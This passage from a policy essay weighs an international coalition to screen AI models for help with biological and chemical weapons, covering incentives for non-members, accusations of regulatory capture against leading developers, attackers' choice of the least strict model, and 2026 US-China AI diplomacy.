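Greater safety doesn't give an outsider a reason to join a screening coalition. Nigeria would be safer if Britain and America tested their models, whether or not Nigeria signed anything. If it joined, it would have to pay for a new regulator and might lose access to a cheap Chinese model, and a country with no frontier developer would add little to anyone's safety by testing at home. Its cooperation would matter more if a developer or data centre moved there to escape the rules, but by then the country would have a commercial reason to refuse.

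A dispute over influenza suggests what might persuade such countries. Around the start of 2007, Indonesia stopped sending samples of the H5N1 bird flu virus to the World Health Organization. Companies abroad were using the samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia could not expect to afford. Sharing them made the world, including Indonesia, safer, but Indonesia still refused until it got something in return. In 2011 the organisation's members agreed that vaccine makers using the samples would give something back, such as money or part of their production.

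A screening coalition could offer a comparable exchange. Members might get dependable access to tested models, help with testing in their own languages, and a vote on the pass mark. India's later history suggests that membership can soften the complaint. India joined the Wassenaar Arrangement in 2017 and the Australia Group in 2018, and it has now signed the San Francisco Declaration, though it still rejects the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

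### Are the leading developers protecting themselves?

Some of the most prominent calls for a coalition come from companies, which have their own motives. At the G7 lunch in June, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed an American-led coalition to shape international rules, while Sam Altman of OpenAI called for an international testing forum. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition*, reports that no binding commitments followed.

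Critics say strict rules would protect the lead of AI companies such as Anthropic. Axios predicted that Amodei's June essay would bring more such accusations, as well as claims that he uses frightening scenarios as marketing. In October 2025, David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, had already accused Anthropic of using fear to capture its regulators.

The charge makes economic sense. A €5 million test would take 0.025% of annual turnover from a developer with €20 billion a year, but 10% from one with €50 million. Amodei's proposals at Évian would also have helped his company, Anthropic, directly. PYMNTS's *Leading AI Execs Call for U.S.-led Coalition to Set AI Rules* (2026) reports that they included structured access to frontier models and a trade in chips that excluded China. The American government had cut Anthropic off from its foreign customers five days earlier, and Chinese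 developers are among its competitors.

Amodei argues in the essay that AI is advancing much faster than legislation, but he answered the charge more directly in 2025, after Sacks made it. He wrote that start-ups are among Anthropic's most important customers, so the company would gain nothing by harming them, and that it had supported a California law that spares small developers. His answer has some merit, because a computing threshold would apply to Anthropic's largest models before it reached most start-ups. But he does not address the rivals that Anthropic has most reason to fear, which are other large developers and the makers of free open-weight models.

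At the same lunch, Altman told the leaders not to hand their responsibilities to "AI labs like mine". Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer but make it enforceable* similarly advises the G7 to accept the executives' offer to help write standards, but to bring governments and civil society into the process and make the results enforceable. That is better than rejecting the offer because of who made it, since the companies know more than anyone else about how their models fail.

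Governments can also make the rules less useful to leading developers by paying for small developers' tests and having people with no stake in any developer set the pass mark. They should be most suspicious when a company asks them to ban an open model that gives less help with weapons than the company's own model does.

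## Would it work without China or the United States?

Suppose six companies supply models good enough to help someone make a biological weapon. Five refuse 99% of dangerous requests and the sixth refuses 50%. The average refusal rate is about 91%, but an attacker who can choose among the six will use the sixth company's model, so he faces a refusal rate of only 50%.

If a coalition made the first five companies refuse 99.9% of requests, the average refusal rate would rise to about 91.6%, but the attacker could still get answers to half his requests from the sixth company. If the sixth were persuaded to refuse 90%, he would get answers to only a tenth. This is the main argument against a coalition without China, whose companies publish many of the best open-weight models. The numbers are invented, but a 50% refusal rate is plausible, since most of the open models in Reflection AI's tests refused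 fewer than half of high-risk biology requests.

The coalition gains little if the sixth model is only slightly weaker than the others. The attacker gets 50 answers from it for every one he gets from the others, so it remains his best choice unless its answers are less than one-fiftieth as useful. This reasoning fails if he is stuck on a step that only the newest models can explain, because a less capable model is then useless to him however many of his questions it answers. The coalition then gains as much time as the sixth company needs to catch up, which may be only a few months.

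The reasoning also fails if the sixth model is hard to get. A service that requires a local phone number and proof of identity would put off many foreign attackers, but they could download an open-weight model without either.

Some attackers won't look for the laxest model. Suppose 80% use whichever of the five strict models they already have, and the other 20% do look for it. Even without the sixth company, the coalition would then cut the share of requests that get an answer from 50%, the rate if all six companies were lax, to about 11% (0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 50%). However, the attackers who look are probably more patient and capable than the rest.

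### Starting with allies

A small group of allies could start sooner. In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons* (2026), published by the Center for European Policy Analysis, a Washington think tank, James Lewis argues more generally that every additional participant makes agreement harder. He also argues that the UN is the wrong place to begin and that company leaders should not negotiate as the equals of states.

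Allies can also share secret test questions, as the Five Eyes countries could through their existing channels. If British and American officials had to write a test with Chinese officials, each side would probably hold back its best questions, because those questions reveal what its experts consider dangerous.

A small group can also grow. The Australia Group began with 15 members and has nearly tripled since. The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature in 1968 without France or China, and both joined in 1992. But 24 years is a very long time in AI, and China still doesn't belong to the Australia Group. Founders who hope that China will join later would also have to avoid rules that exclude it, such as those a coalition built to deny chips to adversaries would have.

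### The case for a wider table

Jordan Ryan's *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies* (2026), published by the Toda Peace Institute, is a reply to Amodei's June essay. Ryan welcomes the proposal for compulsory tests but thinks the coalition is the wrong way to handle a danger that crosses every border. He argues that a serious system needs verification wherever the risks are, not only in friendly countries. It also needs legitimacy, so the states expected to comply must have had some part in writing the rules.

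Ryan points out that the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the IAEA's inspections were designed for rivals as well as friends. Developing countries appear in Amodei's essay only as recipients of benefits, although many are among the most exposed to an attack. Ryan wants the most exposed states to help set the testing standards, and the UN General Assembly to start work on verification before the next big advance in AI. He would give the power to certify the most dangerous systems, and if necessary restrict them, to a body with a broader membership than any one coalition.

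Ryan himself raises the best objection, that the United States rejected inspections for biological weapons in 2001. He concludes that governments should start early on AI because verification is hard. But the Biological Weapons Convention still has no inspectors a quarter-century later, so starting early does not guarantee that verification will follow.

His argument for broad participation also combines two groups of states. Verification requires the few that have leading developers, above all the United States and China. Adding 150 others would make the rules more legitimate but would give inspectors almost no new information. Lewis wants few participants, but he also says that any AI agreement without China is of limited value. Both writers therefore think an agreement among democracies alone is not enough, and they disagree mainly about whether to include the other states.

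One possible compromise is to follow the approach used for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote most of the draft together, and other states then negotiated changes and joined. For screening, the main AI powers would agree on a test, which other countries could amend before it became final. That would take longer than an agreement among allies, but much less time than starting with every member of the UN.

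Lewis warns that China might negotiate merely to slow the United States down. In earlier arms talks, he writes, China took care to propose thresholds that covered American weapons and not its own. An AI threshold could have the same effect by accident. A computing threshold as high as California's, for example, would miss the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5. A threshold based on how much a model helps with weapons would be harder to manipulate.

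### Are biological weapons still too hard to use?

Lewis doubts that an agreement is urgent. He writes that biological weapons are easy to make but hard to use, because they are unpredictable and may infect the attacker. In his view, AI makes it easier to design sophisticated weapons but doesn't change the reasons not to use them or the practical difficulty of using them.

Lewis mentions only a salad bar and a subway car as places where anyone has used a biological weapon. He leaves out important cases, including Japan's spreading of plague in China during the Second World War and the anthrax posted to American politicians and news organisations in 2001, which killed five people. If the subway car refers to the Tokyo attack of 1995, the weapon was sarin, a chemical weapon. The cult responsible, Aum Shinrikyo, had tried biological weapons earlier and failed, which supports Lewis's point about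 difficulty but not his point about disincentives.

Fear of infecting their own side restrains governments and groups with supporters to protect. It does little to restrain someone willing to die, and it hardly applies to anthrax, which doesn't spread from person to person. AI can be dangerous just by helping the few people who already want to carry out such an attack. Mahmood refers to evidence that people have tried to use Claude for bioweapons research, though he gives no details.

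Lewis's argument about the practical difficulty is stronger, since a chatbot cannot supply equipment or experience. But some of the difficulty comes from missing knowledge, which a model can provide. The ministers at Seoul mentioned help with delivering weapons, and Anthropic's CB-1 threshold covers using them as well as making them, so neither assumed that AI could not help at this stage. Lewis cites no evidence that the difficulty is unchanged, but no published trial has measured AI's effect on it, and no other evidence is available to prove him wrong.

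His claim that the weapons are easy to make is more doubtful. In the laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues, few novices completed the central tasks, with or without AI. Making the weapon is hard for novices, and better models might make it easier even if using the weapon stayed as hard as it is now.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss military uses of AI, but their governments had not resumed that dialogue before the 2026 summits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*. Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

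The clearest sign that the two governments have discussed misuse by terrorists or criminals came from Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Bessent said the two countries would set up a protocol on best practices to "make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models" (Avcioglu, *US can hold AI talks with China*, 2026). Five days later, China's foreign ministry confirmed that the leaders had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue on AI (Brookings, *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, 2026). But the official Chinese announcement did not describe the dialogue's scope or content (AI Safety in China, *China-US launch AI dialogue*).

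Bessent was probably concerned about hacking. He didn't mention biological or chemical weapons in the published remarks, and AsiaOne's *US, China are discussing AI guardrails to safeguard most powerful models* describes officials' alarm that criminals or terrorists might use Anthropic's Mythos to disrupt markets and the financial system.

Trump and Xi met in Washington in September. They set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and agreed to create a channel for reporting incidents to each other, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). Xi offered to work together against the "misuse and abuse" of AI, according to the Chinese state news agency's account, as summarised in The Korea Times' *Xi says US, China reach new trade arrangement during summit with Trump* (2026). That phrase could include help with a pathogen, but he is not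 reported to have mentioned pathogens.

On 10 November Bessent said he expected the US and Chinese governments to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This was the closest either government had come to discussing screening with the other. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later, but the reported result concerned military decisions rather than screening. Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*.

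VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that even that agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks. The Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*. Trump announced on 20 November that he and Xi would establish "joint guardrails", but he did not say what they would cover or when negotiations would begin, according to WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026).

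According to Bessent, the US and Chinese governments have discussed keeping powerful models away from non-state actors. There is no public evidence that they have specifically discussed AI help with biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons. They may have done so in private, and Trump's guardrails could still cover it. The leaders were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

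Human control of military AI is easier to agree on than screening because each leader makes a promise only about his own armed forces. A paper from Perry World House (2026), a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, observes that governments have found it relatively easy to disavow letting an algorithm launch a nuclear weapon by itself. A screening agreement would also require each country to impose costs on its companies and let a rival check the results. But the same paper notes that testing practices for commercial AI are already partly public, which makes them easier to write into an agreement than secret military programmes.

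The incident channel might help if a terrorist used a model from one country against the other. But Chinese officials refused to answer American calls on the existing military hotline during the spy balloon dispute of February 2023, according to The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks*. The experts in that article, too, concentrated on nuclear command systems and military cyberattacks, so even the unofficial proposals mostly left out screening AI systems for help with weapons of mass destruction.

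Lewis's condition of a shared sense of threat is partly met. The Los Angeles Times' *AI crisis heightens the stakes of Xi's visit to Washington* (2026) reports that China's spy chief warned in September that runaway AI could threaten Communist Party control, and that an American official thought this reflected private thinking inside Xi's government. That warning was about losing control rather than about terrorists with pathogens. Analysts quoted in ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) do see AI-assisted terrorism as a danger to both countries, but expect competition to prevent substantial cooperation in the near future.

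### Would screening be arms control?

The Los Angeles Times reports that senior American officials doubt they could enforce or verify any AI agreement with China. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank, argues that the analogy with arms control is mistaken, because arms control works by counting and capping weapons, while AI is a general-purpose technology in which countries compete over chips, factories, energy and talent.

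That is a strong objection to a limit on computing power, but a weaker one to screening. Under screening, China could train as many models as it liked, of any size, provided it tested them for help with weapons of mass destruction and kept the dangerous ones behind safeguards.

China could reasonably see screening as arms control, because it would limit the country's freedom to publish its best models. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* argues that Beijing distrusts arms control and would view any agreement limiting its AI capabilities that way. It adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, which frightened Washington and Moscow into their first agreements on nuclear risks nine months later.

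But some weapons agreements did not need a crisis of their own. The Biological Weapons Convention followed a 1969 American decision to give up biological weapons, though no biological attack had brought the superpowers close to war. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a better comparison, because Washington and Moscow agreed to keep nuclear weapons from other countries while they continued to build their own. A screening agreement would likewise stop terrorists from getting dangerous help from AI systems and leave China and the United States free to compete.

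### Should the United States widen its lead first?

According to Mahmood, who doesn't name them, some American policymakers think negotiations should wait. American companies are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones by some estimates, and these policymakers want to increase the lead to as much as two years by closing loopholes in the chip controls. They argue that China would then see it was losing and accept a deal before the terms got worse.

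The economics writer Noah Smith makes a milder version of the argument in Noahpinion's *America is still beating China in the AI race*. He thinks China is much more likely to cooperate on safety if the United States is comfortably ahead, so even people who mainly want cooperation should protect the lead. In May, Bessent likewise attributed the talks with China to America's lead. Amodei wants democracies to keep a lead "as large as possible", according to NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower*, but that is not quite the same as refusing to negotiate until they have it.

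Mahmood also argues from history that strategic arms agreements came either when the two sides were about equal or when one concluded that it couldn't win. Supporters of a two-year lead are counting on the second possibility. His rule doesn't fit the Non-Proliferation Treaty well, though. In 1968 the United States had about three times as many nuclear warheads as the Soviet Union, and the two still cooperated, because neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

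Widening the lead would also take time. Suppose the lead is nine months now and better chip controls slow China to half the American pace. The lead then grows by half a month every month, so it takes 30 months to reach two years. By then, Chinese models would match the American models of six months from now. Chinese companies could therefore publish models as capable as today's best long before the negotiations began, and Anthropic already treats today's best models as reaching its CB-1 threshold.

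The delay would have some value of its own. If the lead stayed at nine months, then by the end of the same period Chinese models would match the level that American models will reach 21 months from now, and they might be much more dangerous. This is an argument for chip controls, but it does not require anyone to postpone talks about screening.

Peter Salib, a law professor, argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that China won't agree to a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place. He still wants the United States to threaten to throttle China's progress, but as a way to get a deal that binds both sides. His approach is more persuasive than the plan to stay ahead of China, because a threat works better if the other side can end it by agreeing to a deal.

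Chinese state media make the same complaint more sharply. Global Times' *US should not view AI devt through lens of 'hegemonic preservation'* warns that the language of arms control could be used to write existing inequalities into international rules. It says that pressure will make China build up its own capacity, and that Washington may then treat that as a new threat and add restrictions. An official newspaper has an obvious interest in saying so, but some of the evidence fits. Bessent said China was ordering few of the Nvidia chips it was allowed to buy while it tried to develop its own, though he thought China was many years behind.

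It isn't clear that the United States could get a two-year lead anyway. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* argues that export controls have slowed China's progress but only postponed its catching up, partly because Chinese researchers learned to use scarce chips more efficiently. China can also retaliate by restricting rare earths, which American weapons makers need. And a bigger lead might make the United States less willing to offer anything in return.

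The United States and China would do better to talk now about a narrow test of whether AI models help with weapons, and to keep the argument about chips separate. Either country could stop publishing models that help terrorists without losing its position in the AI race. If China refuses to test, relief from some chip controls would be a natural offer in exchange.

### If the United States stays out

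The US could instead be the country that stays out. If Trump keeps rejecting worldwide AI regulation, Britain, the EU, Canada, Japan and others might have to go ahead without the United States.

A coalition without the United States would face a different problem from one without China. In the example of the six companies, the American developers are mostly among the five strict ones, but they are strict by choice and could relax their safeguards if competitors did. The coalition would want to make those voluntary practices mandatory. It would have a reasonable chance of doing so for models sold on its territory, because American companies want European and Japanese customers and own property there, and the EU can already fine them.

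Without the United States, the coalition would lose its strongest sanction, the supply of American chips. The Netherlands could in theory withhold ASML's chip-making machines, but the most advanced ones use light sources made in California, so Washington would have a say. Members would also struggle to test models that an American developer kept at home, as Britain found in September. Testing models for help with nuclear weapons would be less of a problem, since Britain and France have their own weapons experts, although Britain couldn't freely pass on design information it had received from the Americans.

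The United States might also punish the members. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American companies. In November 2026 he said he would not let American companies build data centres abroad, according to WGCU. If he did this, foreign governments would eventually have fewer American servers within their borders to inspect or switch off.

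China might join a coalition that the United States had rejected, since it says it wants the UN to play the central role. Its membership would bring in the makers of many of the open models that an attacker could most easily get. But Chinese companies would object to tests that their American rivals could avoid at home, just as American companies now object by pointing to China. China would probably agree to exchange information and methods long before it accepted a binding duty to withhold a model.

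If both countries stayed out, the remaining members could still make American companies test the models they sell in Europe or Japan. They could do much less about a Chinese developer that published its model weights and wanted nothing from them. They would depend mainly on domestic controls over DNA orders and chemicals to stop someone from using those weights to make a weapon, and they can impose those controls without anyone else's agreement.
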